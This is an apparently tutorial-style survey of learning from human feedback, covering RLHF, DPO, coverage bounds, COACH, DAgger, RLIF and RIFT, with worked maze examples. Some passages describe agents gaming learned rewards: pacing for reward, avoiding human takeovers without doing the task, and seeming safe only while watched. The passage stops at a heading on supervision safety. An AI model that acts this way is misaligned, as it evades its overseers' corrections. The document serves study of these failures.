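1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's attempts, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
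3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far.

The program trains several reward models and sends a person the pairs on which their predictions differ most to compare. It sends pairs less often as training goes on, but doesn't stop, because the agent keeps reaching new situations.

The person's answers keep changing the agent as it trains, so they are live input, even though the person watches short recordings rather than the agent itself. Later papers on live scoring nevertheless call comparisons offline. In the GUIDE paper, Zhang and colleagues describe comparison methods as offline and unable to support real-time guidance. Ji and Chen cite Christiano's paper as an example of learning from "offline datasets", although they also describe a loop in which people judge new batches of recordings and the policy changes in response. Only the recordings in that loop are offline, because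 the policy keeps learning from new judgments.

On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano's agents learned from 700 human comparisons per task and nearly matched a standard algorithm that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the game's own points, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run.

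In one test, Christiano and colleagues changed only the timing of the human comparisons. They trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless, repetitive volleys. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

The test is informative because so little else changed, but it put the fixed dataset at a disadvantage. The early comparisons showed only the play of a nearly untrained agent, and recordings of skilled play might have worked much better. Also, a program that knew the true reward, rather than people, judged the comparisons.

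### From a fixed dataset to a policy

Most offline preference learning today trains language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. A *reference model*, already trained on examples of good answers, writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Once the dataset is complete, a developer can use it in two ways.

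*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model r. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ gives the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers y⁺, the same formula that Pref-GUIDE applies to pairs of live scores. The policy π then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

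expected r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Both answers to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the first loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

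L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)))

At the junction, the maze robot's reference policy turns left or right with equal probability. People who compare recordings of the two turns prefer the left one in 73 cases out of 100. The reward model fits these preferences best when it scores left about 1 higher than right, since σ(1) is about 0.73. With β = 0.5, the best policy then makes left e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as right, so the robot turns left about 88 per cent of the time.

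DPO reaches the same policy directly. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and the average loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.583, when the policy makes left 7.4 times as likely as right.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and many researchers came to regard the two as equivalent. They are equivalent in the example, but only because the dataset compares every action the robot can take.

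### An action that nobody compared

Now give the junction a third exit, straight on. The reference policy goes left 45 per cent of the time, right 45 per cent and straight on 10 per cent, but the dataset still compares only left and right. Researchers call this a problem of *coverage*, which is the extent to which the data include the behaviour that a learned policy might choose. All of these policies fit the dataset equally well:

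| Left | Right | Straight on | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 0.583 |
| 44.0% | 6.0% | 50% | 0.583 |
| 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% | 0.583 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of left to right, so how often the trained robot goes straight depends on its starting point and how its network generalises from the two turns in the data.

In RLHF, the value of the third exit is also a guess, but the guess can do less damage. During reinforcement learning the robot sometimes goes straight on, and the move is scored by the reward model and included in the KL penalty. Suppose the designer limits predicted rewards to between −1 and 1, and the model gives left 1 and right 0. The best policy then goes straight on between 0.4 and 16 per cent of the time, whatever the model predicts for that exit. If the guess is wrong, the training will not correct it.

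Fresh human judgements can correct the guess. If people prefer left to straight on in 82 of 100 comparisons of the robot's new attempts, the reward for straight on is about 1.5 below the reward for left, or −0.5. The best policy then goes straight on about 1 per cent of the time. A live trainer could start correcting the guess as soon as the robot tries the exit, without waiting for 100 comparisons.

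People giving new scores or comparisons can only judge actions the agent has tried. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about online preference methods, which remain limited by what the learner produces. If the robot never goes straight on, people can't judge that action, but a trainer who takes over the controls can drive it straight on.

### What coverage guarantees

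Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this difference in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call a method "online" if the policy keeps producing new answers during training and a reward model scores them. The reward model is trained on the fixed dataset, so neither method they compare uses new human input.

They define two conditions, assuming that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset:

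- *Global coverage*: for every possible policy π and every answer y, the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) is at most some number C.
- *Local coverage*: the same limit holds, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is very demanding. A policy could put all its probability on a single answer, so if the reference model gives some answer a chance of one in a million, C has to be at least a million.

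With global coverage, DPO's suboptimality gap, which here means how far the learned policy falls short of the best one after the KL penalty, is at most

constant × C × √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's answers. RLHF has a bound of the same form that needs only local coverage, as long as the reward model's predictions stay within a limit R. This limit keeps the KL divergence below 2R/β, which is 4 in the junction example, so it doesn't matter how well the data cover policies further away. The local C is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

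Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee. Song and colleagues show this with an example of three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for the other two are each 0.1 too low and β is 0.5. Each of those two then gets e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 18 per cent goes to the third answer. Because the reference model never gives that answer, the KL divergence and the policy's shortfall both become infinite.

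This is a worst case. The infinite shortfall comes from the KL penalty, and the third answer might be harmless. Networks can also generalise correctly to answers outside the data. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features, DPO and RLHF both raised the probability of the best answer, even though the comparisons covered only 50 other answers. When the answers had no features in common, DPO gave more probability to unseen answers without any evidence that they were good.

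Song and colleagues tested whether a model's new answers can improve training even without preference labels. They trained models to summarise forum posts with DPO and added a KL penalty calculated on those answers. For the larger of two models, the penalty raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The gain is modest and the method still did worse than full RLHF, so coverage probably isn't RLHF's only advantage.

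### Does coverage explain the gap in practice?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this and other explanations. They used a large "golden" preference model in place of people to label four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on those labels. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which judged the policy's new answers during training. Both methods used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO's.

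At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online method generally won more comparisons on all four datasets, and its best results were better. This result is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. Both methods eventually got worse with training because each began to exploit errors in its data or preference model.

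To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers saved every answer and label from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. This policy had the same data as the online one, yet on three of the datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Training on the final online policy's high-quality answers didn't help much either. The best offline results came from data that resembled the starting policy's own answers.

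The order of the data therefore seems to matter as well as its coverage. An online learner trains on its current mistakes, while a learner given shuffled data also trains on mistakes it hasn't made yet or no longer makes. But the finding depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the better answer in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Shuffled data also came closer to online results with larger models on two of the three tasks in that test.

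Neither method received new labels from the golden model during training, so the online advantage came from judging fresh answers with a smaller preference model trained on the original data. That model agreed with the golden one less often as the policy moved away from this data. New human judgements should help most at that point, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Preference learning in rounds

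Iterated preference learning falls between learning from live input and learning from a fixed dataset. The current policy produces a batch of answers, people or a program compare them, the policy trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. Shorter rounds make the method more like live training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that produced the answers received the latest weights. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it separately on maths problems and on ordinary requests to a chatbot:

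| Training | When the answer-producing model was updated | Maths test: correct | Chat test: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Semi-online training was about as good as fully online training. Updating only every 100 steps still gave 58.9 per cent on the maths test. If this also holds for human judgements, people could judge in batches rather than continuously with little loss in performance. However, a program checked the maths answers and a reward model scored the chat answers, both immediately and by a consistent standard. The chat test also used a language model as its judge, and with a different judge the gap between offline and online DPO shrank from 30 to 22 percentage points.

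In theory, the advantage of fresh data grows as the required accuracy rises. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain that each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative. To reach an error of ε, a learner restricted to the initial policy's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, while a learner that gets fresh batches needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore take 100 times as many comparisons offline, but only about twice as many with fresh batches.

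The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that the policy has a simple, linear form. Each batch must also meet a minimum size, which can be enormous if the initial policy rarely gives good answers. Kim and colleagues report that fresh data also helped in experiments with language models. They also designed a way to choose particularly informative pairs before training, and with this method two rounds are enough in theory. A developer who can have people label only two batches might therefore gain more from choosing the pairs well than from adding rounds.

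Other recent work qualifies the case for fresh data:

- *Old judgements.* In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model supplies preferences for training a larger one. The paper warns that such methods may do poorly in repeated online rounds unless the reward model also keeps up with the changing policy.
- *The cost of judging.* *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods have to consult a person or reward model frequently. As a compromise, it generates a batch of new answers before training and mixes them with older data.
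- *The cost of acting.* *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that carry out long research tasks, where every new attempt is expensive. It uses DPO on about 21,000 fixed pairs, which come from matching a model's two best attempts at each task with its two worst.

These arguments are mostly about cost. They are consistent with the claim that fresh data help when the judgements are good, and *OffSeeker*'s choice makes sense even if online training would produce a somewhat better agent.

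### What ten minutes of human time yields

GUIDE's trainers give two scores a second, or about 1,200 in ten minutes. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so they would make 120 to 200 in the same time. GUIDE's trainers therefore produce six to ten times as many judgements, but not necessarily that much more information.

Successive scores largely repeat each other because, half a second later, the agent is usually still in the same corridor and the trainer's hand has barely moved. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps. Then 1,200 scores determine the average about as precisely as 63 independent scores would. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 400 independent scores.

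Some comparisons are also more informative than others. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. If 95 per cent of people would choose the same clip, the answer carries about 0.3 bits on average. A program can look for pairs whose answers are harder to predict, as Christiano and colleagues did, but in some tasks their selection rule worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Longer clips also made each comparison more useful, because people needed time to understand what was happening in a short one.

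If a person scores an agent live for ten minutes, their feedback covers only those ten minutes. Comparisons can sample a much longer run. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with feedback on less than 1 per cent of their interactions. Such sampling is essential for Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of play to learn. Labels were also fairly cheap. The team estimated that about 5,000 comparisons for one Atari game cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost 25 dollars.

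They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them, but they published no figure for how often people agreed. In a separate test, a program gave the reward model either comparisons or exact scores for the same kinds of clips. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where rewards varied widely in size, while neither was consistently better in Atari. The program made no mistakes, so the test measured how easily a network learns from each form without the effect of human error.

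The best measure of how well a method uses human time is how good the agent becomes. Neither GUIDE nor Christiano's study had the same people spend equal time giving live scores and comparisons on the same task, so it is unknown which kind of feedback would produce the better agent after ten minutes.

### Choosing between them

| | Live scores and corrections | Preference learning in rounds | Offline preference learning |
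|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour people judge | The current agent's | A recent version's | An earlier version's or another model's |
| When a judgement takes effect | During the session | In the next round | When training begins, after all the judgements are in |
| Time to reflect | Often a second or less | As long as the developer allows | As long as the developer allows |
| Agreement between people | Hard to measure, because usually one person judges each session | Several people can judge the same pair | Several people can judge the same pair |
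| Inspection and reuse | The agent learns from input before anyone checks it, and old scores may reflect a standard that has changed | Developers can check each batch, but old batches become less relevant | Developers can check the whole dataset and use it for other models |
| Cost | A person's attention throughout the session | Repeated labelling and training | One round of labelling, or none if a suitable dataset exists |
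| Risk during collection | A partly trained agent acts, perhaps on real equipment | Depends on where each new version acts | Low if the recordings already exist |

Live input is the better choice when mistakes are easy to see, hard to predict and quick to correct, as when a robot is learning to insert a plug. The robot moves slowly enough for a person to follow, so the trainer misses little and can take over to demonstrate a movement the robot would never have tried. A fixed dataset would have to cover every way the plug could get stuck.

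Offline comparisons are better when judging an output takes longer than producing it. Someone who compares two long answers to a medical question may need to look up the facts, and a developer may want several doctors to judge the same pair before a model learns from it. A live score given in half a second would mostly reflect how good the answer sounded. The dataset still has to resemble the trained model's outputs, so offline training suits small changes to a model that already gives mostly good answers.

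Working in rounds is usually worth the extra labelling if the task needs careful judgement and the policy is likely to change a lot. People can take their time, and they will see any new mistakes the policy makes in the next batch. The choice also doesn't have to be permanent. Recordings of live sessions can become an offline dataset, as they did for Ji and Chen, and a policy trained offline can be the starting point for a live session.

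## What can be proved about the policy that results?

Several live-training methods have mathematical guarantees, but each holds only if the trainer gives input in a particular way. Most of these guarantees also apply to the long-run result of training rather than the result of ten minutes of scoring.

### COACH: a local optimum if the scores match the advantage

COACH treats a score as an estimate of an action's advantage. Its guarantee rests on the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues start from a standard formula for this direction:

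∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a)

Here ρ is the expected return and d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. COACH's average update points the same way, for the following reason:

1. The agent takes action a with probability π(s, a), and COACH then changes the parameters by α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).
2. Averaging over the actions multiplies each possible update by π(s, a), which cancels the division. The average update in a state is α Σ f ∇π(s, a).
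3. Suppose the score f equals Q(s, a) − v(s) on average, where v(s) is the same for every action in the state. The update is then α Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a) − α v(s) Σ ∇π(s, a).
4. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the last term disappears. What remains, averaged over the states, is α∇ρ.

With a small enough learning rate, COACH improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would raise the return. This policy can be much worse than the best one. For example, a robot that has learned to take a long detour will keep taking it if every slight change makes the trip longer.

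If the scores are advantages, v(s) is the state's value, but the third step shows that the trainer doesn't have to get it right. At the maze junction, a robot that turns left half the time should receive +1.62 for left and −1.62 for right. If a single parameter controls the choice of turn, ∇π is 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right, so the average update is 0.81 times the learning rate. A trainer who scores both turns 5 points lower produces exactly the same average update.

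This makes the virtual dog experiment weaker evidence against COACH than it first appears. Participants' harsh scores for an average step would not harm learning if they had marked down every other action in that state by the same amount. The experiment compared scores for only one action, so it can't show whether they would have.

Losing the size of the advantage is more serious. Suppose a robot can't tell six equally common junctions apart, so one parameter sets how often it turns left at all of them. At one junction, left is worth 10 points more than right, and at each of the other five it is worth 1 point less. Always turning left is worth 5 points more in total than always turning right. But if the trainer gives +1 for every better turn and −1 for every worse one, the scores favour left by 2 points at one junction and right by 10 points across the others, so COACH learns to turn right.

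### E-COACH: three kinds of feedback

The argument above covers the basic update rule, without the trace that spread each score over the TurtleBot's earlier actions. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed a version with a trace, called E-COACH (episodic COACH). They wanted it to work with trainers whose habits are unknown, so they considered three kinds of feedback:

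- *Reward feedback* is the reward that the task gives for the step.
- *Policy feedback* is 1 if the action is the one the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise.
- *Advantage feedback* is the action's advantage under the current policy.

At step t of an episode, E-COACH makes two updates:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

The record e doesn't fade, so each score affects every earlier action in the episode. The action at step t is therefore weighted by γᵗ times the discounted sum of scores from that step onwards. With reward feedback, that sum is on average Q(s, a), so the total update follows the policy gradient. With advantage feedback, each score measures an action against the agent's own average, so the later scores average out to zero and only the advantage of the action at step t remains. Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where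 the gradient is zero but the policy could still improve.

Their five-state example shows how the discount factor γ can change which action is best. The agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and then nothing. Going left is therefore worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9, so the agent should go right.

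The original COACH has no discount factor. If its eligibility trace doesn't decay, it credits the first step left with 4 + 10 = 14 points and the step right with 10, so the agent goes left whatever the discount. E-COACH halves the second reward, which lowers the credit for going left to 4 + 5 = 9 points, so the agent goes right.

However, COACH's trace fades at a rate set by λ, so the credit for going left is 4 + 10λ. At the TurtleBot's usual λ of 0.95, this is 13.5 and the agent still chooses wrongly, but at λ = 0.5 it is 9 and the agent chooses correctly. A designer who knows the task's discount factor could therefore solve this example by setting λ to that value. Shah and colleagues object that COACH would still give late steps of an episode as much weight as early ones, which can matter when the same parameters control both. They also cite behavioural evidence that people rarely give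 reward feedback, so human trainers may seldom cause this failure.

### Two gaps in the E-COACH proofs

The proof for policy feedback assumes an endless series of scores. A policy that always matches the trainer's intention earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mismatch removes a term. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and the scores usually end with them. In the corridor with the treasure, the agent can then earn more by pacing back and forth than by finishing, which is the familiar positive reward cycle, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

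In tests on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. The paper doesn't specify whether policy feedback continued after the agent reached the goal. The proof assumes that training gets close to a policy with the highest possible total score, although the analysis of reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

The other gap affects all three kinds of feedback. The proofs treat the policy as fixed for a whole episode, but the algorithm updates it at every step. By the tenth step, nine scores may have changed the policy, and the record e mixes terms from up to ten policies. The later advantages no longer have to average to zero. Shah and colleagues don't discuss this.

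A small learning rate keeps the error small. Under the basic COACH rule with a learning rate of 0.01, a single "+1" at the junction would raise the chance of a left turn from 50 per cent to only about 50.1 per cent. A rate of 1 would raise it to 62 per cent. The theory is more accurate at the lower rate, but a trainer who wants to see the robot respond needs the higher one. The program could remove the error by saving its updates until the episode ends, but the trainer would then see no effect until the next attempt.

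With reward feedback, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy, rather than only a local optimum, as long as each action's average score stays fixed and the agent keeps trying every action. With advantage feedback, the scores change as the policy changes, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning converges.

### Adding scores to a task's own reward

GUIDE adds the trainer's scores to a reward that the task already supplies. A designer may hope that the scores will only speed up learning and leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when this is true. The added reward F for moving from state s to state s′ has to be a difference in *potential*:

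F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any fixed function of the state. Over an episode, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(start). This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the treasure: −2 at the start, −1 in the next cell and 0 at the treasure. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are:

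- 1.1 for the first step forward
- 1 for the step onto the treasure
- −0.8 for a step back to the start.

Walking straight to the treasure earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Pacing forever earns (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.81) = 2 as well, so the agent gains nothing by pacing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best. A trainer's scores rarely meet the condition, because trainers judge actions and don't have to take back their praise when the agent retreats.

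GUIDE's limit of 1 point per score prevents the agent from gaining reward by walking in circles, but the trainer can still change which route is best. At the junction, the task's own reward makes the short route on the left worth 7.1 and the loop on the right about 3.85. Suppose the trainer likes to see the agent explore and gives +1 for every step of the loop and −1 for every step of the short route. The loop is then worth 7.29 and the short route 5.2.

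A designer could get the guarantee back by asking people to rate situations instead of actions and using the ratings as Φ. This works only if the ratings stay fixed, which is difficult because people's standards drift. A program can also reduce the weight of the scores to zero over time, leaving only the task's reward. Either way, the guarantee is that the best policy under the handwritten reward stays the best. If that reward is wrong, the trainer may want the scores to change the result.

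### DAgger: one mistake need not ruin the attempt

For methods that copy the trainer's actions, the main question is how much a small error rate lowers performance over a long task. Suppose a task has T steps and each bad step loses 1 point. A policy copied from demonstrations makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the trainer would meet. In the worst case, the first mistake leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, and it gets every later step wrong. The usual bound on the extra points lost, compared with the trainer, is T²ε.

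DAgger trains on the states the agent reaches, so the agent also learns what to do after a mistake. If each mistake loses at most u points when the trainer takes over afterwards, an agent that makes mistakes at a rate of ε per step loses about uTε more points than the trainer over T steps. This gap grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, a contrast Luo and colleagues also draw in their RLIF paper.

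For a 100-step task with a 1 per cent error rate, the bound T²ε is 100 lost steps, which only means that every step might go wrong. Adding up, over all the steps, the chance that the first mistake has already happened gives a more precise worst case of 37 lost steps. If a mistake takes at most 5 steps to repair, DAgger loses about 5 steps in total. For a 200-step task, the more precise worst case is 114 lost steps, and DAgger loses about 10.

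Ross, Gordon and Bagnell derived DAgger's guarantee in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). "No-regret" means that over many rounds, the learner's average error approaches that of the best single policy for all the states collected. The guarantee requires the trainer to supply good actions in those states. HG-DAgger doesn't meet this requirement because the trainer doesn't label the states where the agent began to drift. The bound also compares the agent with the trainer, so it doesn't ensure good performance if the trainer is poor. If a mistake can't be repaired, as when a Jenga tower falls, u is as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

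Later theory also qualifies that advantage. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), plain imitation has the best possible worst-case guarantee when the expert's effort is measured in whole attempts labelled, so interactive methods can't improve on it. They can need less help when effort is measured in single labelled states, provided the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. Counting states suits a trainer who takes over for a few seconds at a time, though it leaves out the time spent watching.

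### RLIF: a bound that depends on the trainer's judgement

RLIF gives the agent a penalty for causing a takeover, so its guarantee needs a model of when trainers intervene. Luo and colleagues assume that the trainer takes over with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when

Q_ref(s, trainer's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref contains the action values by which the trainer judges, and δ is the trainer's tolerance. The values belong to a *reference policy*, which may be better than the trainer's own driving. The agent's suboptimality gap is then at most

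min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_trainer) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\*, V_ref and V_trainer are the expected returns of the best policy, the reference policy and the trainer. ε is the share of visited states in which the agent acts differently from the trainer, or the share in which it acts differently from the reference policy, whichever is larger. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_trainer in place of the minimum.

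Suppose the three returns are 100, 95 and 87, δ is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the agent never acts like the trainer. The last term is then 10, so RLIF's gap is at most 5 + 10 = 15 and DAgger's is at most 13 + 10 = 23.

The proof's assumptions rule out a much larger benefit from a clumsy trainer with good judgement, although the formula alone suggests one is possible. In the proof, the trainer steps in whenever the agent's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's. The proof also assumes that the trainer's own actions would never call for a takeover. Each of the trainer's actions is therefore at most δ worse than the reference policy's, which limits the difference in return to δ / (1 − γ), or 10 points in this example. So the theorem can't explain why the agent in the Hopper experiment did so much better than its weakest trainer.

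The rule in the simulations compared the agent with the trainer, so an agent that copied a clumsy trainer would have triggered takeovers only by chance. Something else must have led RLIF to a better policy, possibly the starting data. For Hopper, Luo and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 50 recorded expert runs and gave every step a reward of 0, the same as a step without a takeover. This gave the agent examples of excellent behaviour that appeared free of mistakes.

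The quality of the judging function still mattered. With the weakest trainer in Walker, the agent scored 103 when the judging function came from very good runs, 67 when it came from mediocre ones, and 34 when it came from poor ones.

### When people really step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested the assumption about timing with eight people, who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. It trained a strong policy for each task and used that policy's values to judge the robot's actions. Compared with the best action, the robot's action just before a takeover was hardly any worse than its actions at other times. People stepped in when the estimated value, a measure of progress, had stopped rising or had begun to fall.

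RLIF's model assumes that only the current state and action matter, but the penalty can also depend on earlier steps. If the robot arm hovers above the socket, the first second brings no penalty, but the same command in the same position may bring −1 a few seconds later. A learner without a memory of recent steps therefore receives contradictory labels.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also built simulated trainers that step in when progress stalls. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with these trainers as with real people. Simulated trainers that followed RLIF's rule matched the human ranking less closely. The team tuned its trainers on human data and had a small sample of eight people, so the match may be less exact elsewhere.

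Their own method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to every step the trainer drives. The bonus isn't a difference in potential, so it could change the best policy. Q-OIL therefore keeps the bonus out of the value estimates for the steps before a takeover, where it would make the mistake that led to the takeover look attractive. The team argues that the bonus fades as takeovers become a smaller part of the replay buffer. That is true of actions the robot also tries by itself. An action that only the trainer has taken keeps its full bonus, though the bonus also encourages the robot to try it.

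### RIFT: choosing among policies that avoid takeovers

Even a trainer with perfect timing may leave much of the task unspecified. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a policy by its *occupancy*, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The occupancies of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of these shares, so it is lowest at a corner, along an edge or across a flat side. If several policies have this lowest rate, takeovers can't be used to tell which one is best.

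At a junction with three exits, the solid is a triangle whose corners are "always left", "always right" and "always straight on". If the trainer stops the robot only when it goes straight on, the lowest takeover rate is zero, and every mixture of left and right achieves it. These policies form one edge of the triangle, and their returns range from 3.85 to 7.1. If the trainer also stops right turns, only "always left" has a takeover rate of zero, and it is the best policy.

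Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for picking one of the remaining takeover-free policies suits every task, because whichever policy the rule picks, another would be better under some reward. The designer therefore has to supply extra information.

Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), gets it from a *prior policy* π₀, such as one copied from demonstrations. RIFT maximises the expected discounted sum of

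−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π, π₀)

where φ is the chance of a takeover and ω is a small weight. The KL penalty is the same kind that keeps a language model close to its reference model in RLHF. As ω approaches zero, the result is the takeover-free policy closest to the prior one.

Suppose the prior policy goes left 60 per cent of the time, right 30 per cent and straight on 10 per cent. If this is the only choice the robot makes, RIFT removes straight on and keeps the ratio of left to right, so the robot goes left 67 per cent of the time and earns about 6.0 on average. RLIF's usual algorithm favours randomness when the rewards are equal, so it would go left half the time and earn about 5.5. RIFT does better here only because the prior policy already favoured left, which earns more than right.

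The paper proves that an exact RIFT solution causes no more takeovers than the prior policy. It describes RIFT as a provable improvement over that policy, but the return can still fall. For example, if the trainer stops left turns because the passage looks narrow, RIFT sends the robot right every time, and the return drops to 3.85 with no takeovers.

### How RIFT performed

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on landing a simulated spacecraft and on two simulated running and walking tasks. A program with a near-optimal policy acted as the trainer and could only trigger an emergency stop. RLIF therefore had to learn without the corrections that its developers had included. In one landing test, the program stopped the craft if it came down too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, RLIF by staying away from the ground and RIFT by landing.

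They also made the stops late, unreliable or needless. These are the success rates for landing:

| Fault in the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% chance of missing each step that calls for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| 80% chance of a needless stop during an attempt | 47% | 92% |
| 99% chance of a needless stop during an attempt | 59% | 61% |

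RLIF's results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences within its column mean little. RIFT clearly leads until almost every attempt ends in a needless stop. Late stops barely harm RIFT because the prior policy already encodes much of what landing requires.

A prior policy built only from information in the takeovers landed the craft in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate. The other prior policies came from copying the near-optimal policy that also decided when to stop the craft. Real demonstrations would be less consistent and might share the trainer's blind spots.

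RIFT also depends on how the program records a stop. When a stop occurs, RIFT keeps an estimate of the reward that would have followed. If the program instead treated the stop as the end of all future reward, the agent would learn to avoid stops above all else, even when the penalty for a stop is zero.

No people took part in these tests, and each training run lasted 2.5 million steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to supervise each run for about 69 hours.

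### The guarantees and their assumptions

| Result | Main assumptions | What happens when they fail |
|---|---|---|
| COACH reaches a local optimum | Scores equal the advantage on average, apart from an offset shared by all actions in a state | Scores of +1 and −1 can favour many small gains over one large one |
| E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point | The policy stays fixed during an episode; policy feedback never ends | Updates drift away from the policy gradient; the agent may avoid finishing |
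| Potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy | Each bonus is a difference in a fixed potential | The agent may go in circles or take a worse route that the trainer praises |
| DAgger's loss grows with T, not T² | A skilled trainer labels the states the agent reaches, and mistakes are cheap to repair | The agent copies the trainer's faults, or one mistake ruins the attempt |
| RLIF's gap stays within its bound | Takeovers depend on the current action's value, and the trainer would not interrupt their own driving | The penalty falls on harmless actions, or the agent avoids takeovers without doing the task |
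| RIFT causes no more takeovers than its prior policy | The chance of a takeover depends only on state and action, and training finds the exact optimum | The takeover rate may not fall; even when it does, the agent may get worse at the task |

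## Does a watching human make the agent safe?

A trainer may prevent harm while the agent is learning, but the agent may still behave badly once the trainer has gone. A robot may have caused no harm in training only because someone kept stopping it, so its training record alone is weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised.

### Reaction time and the speed of harm

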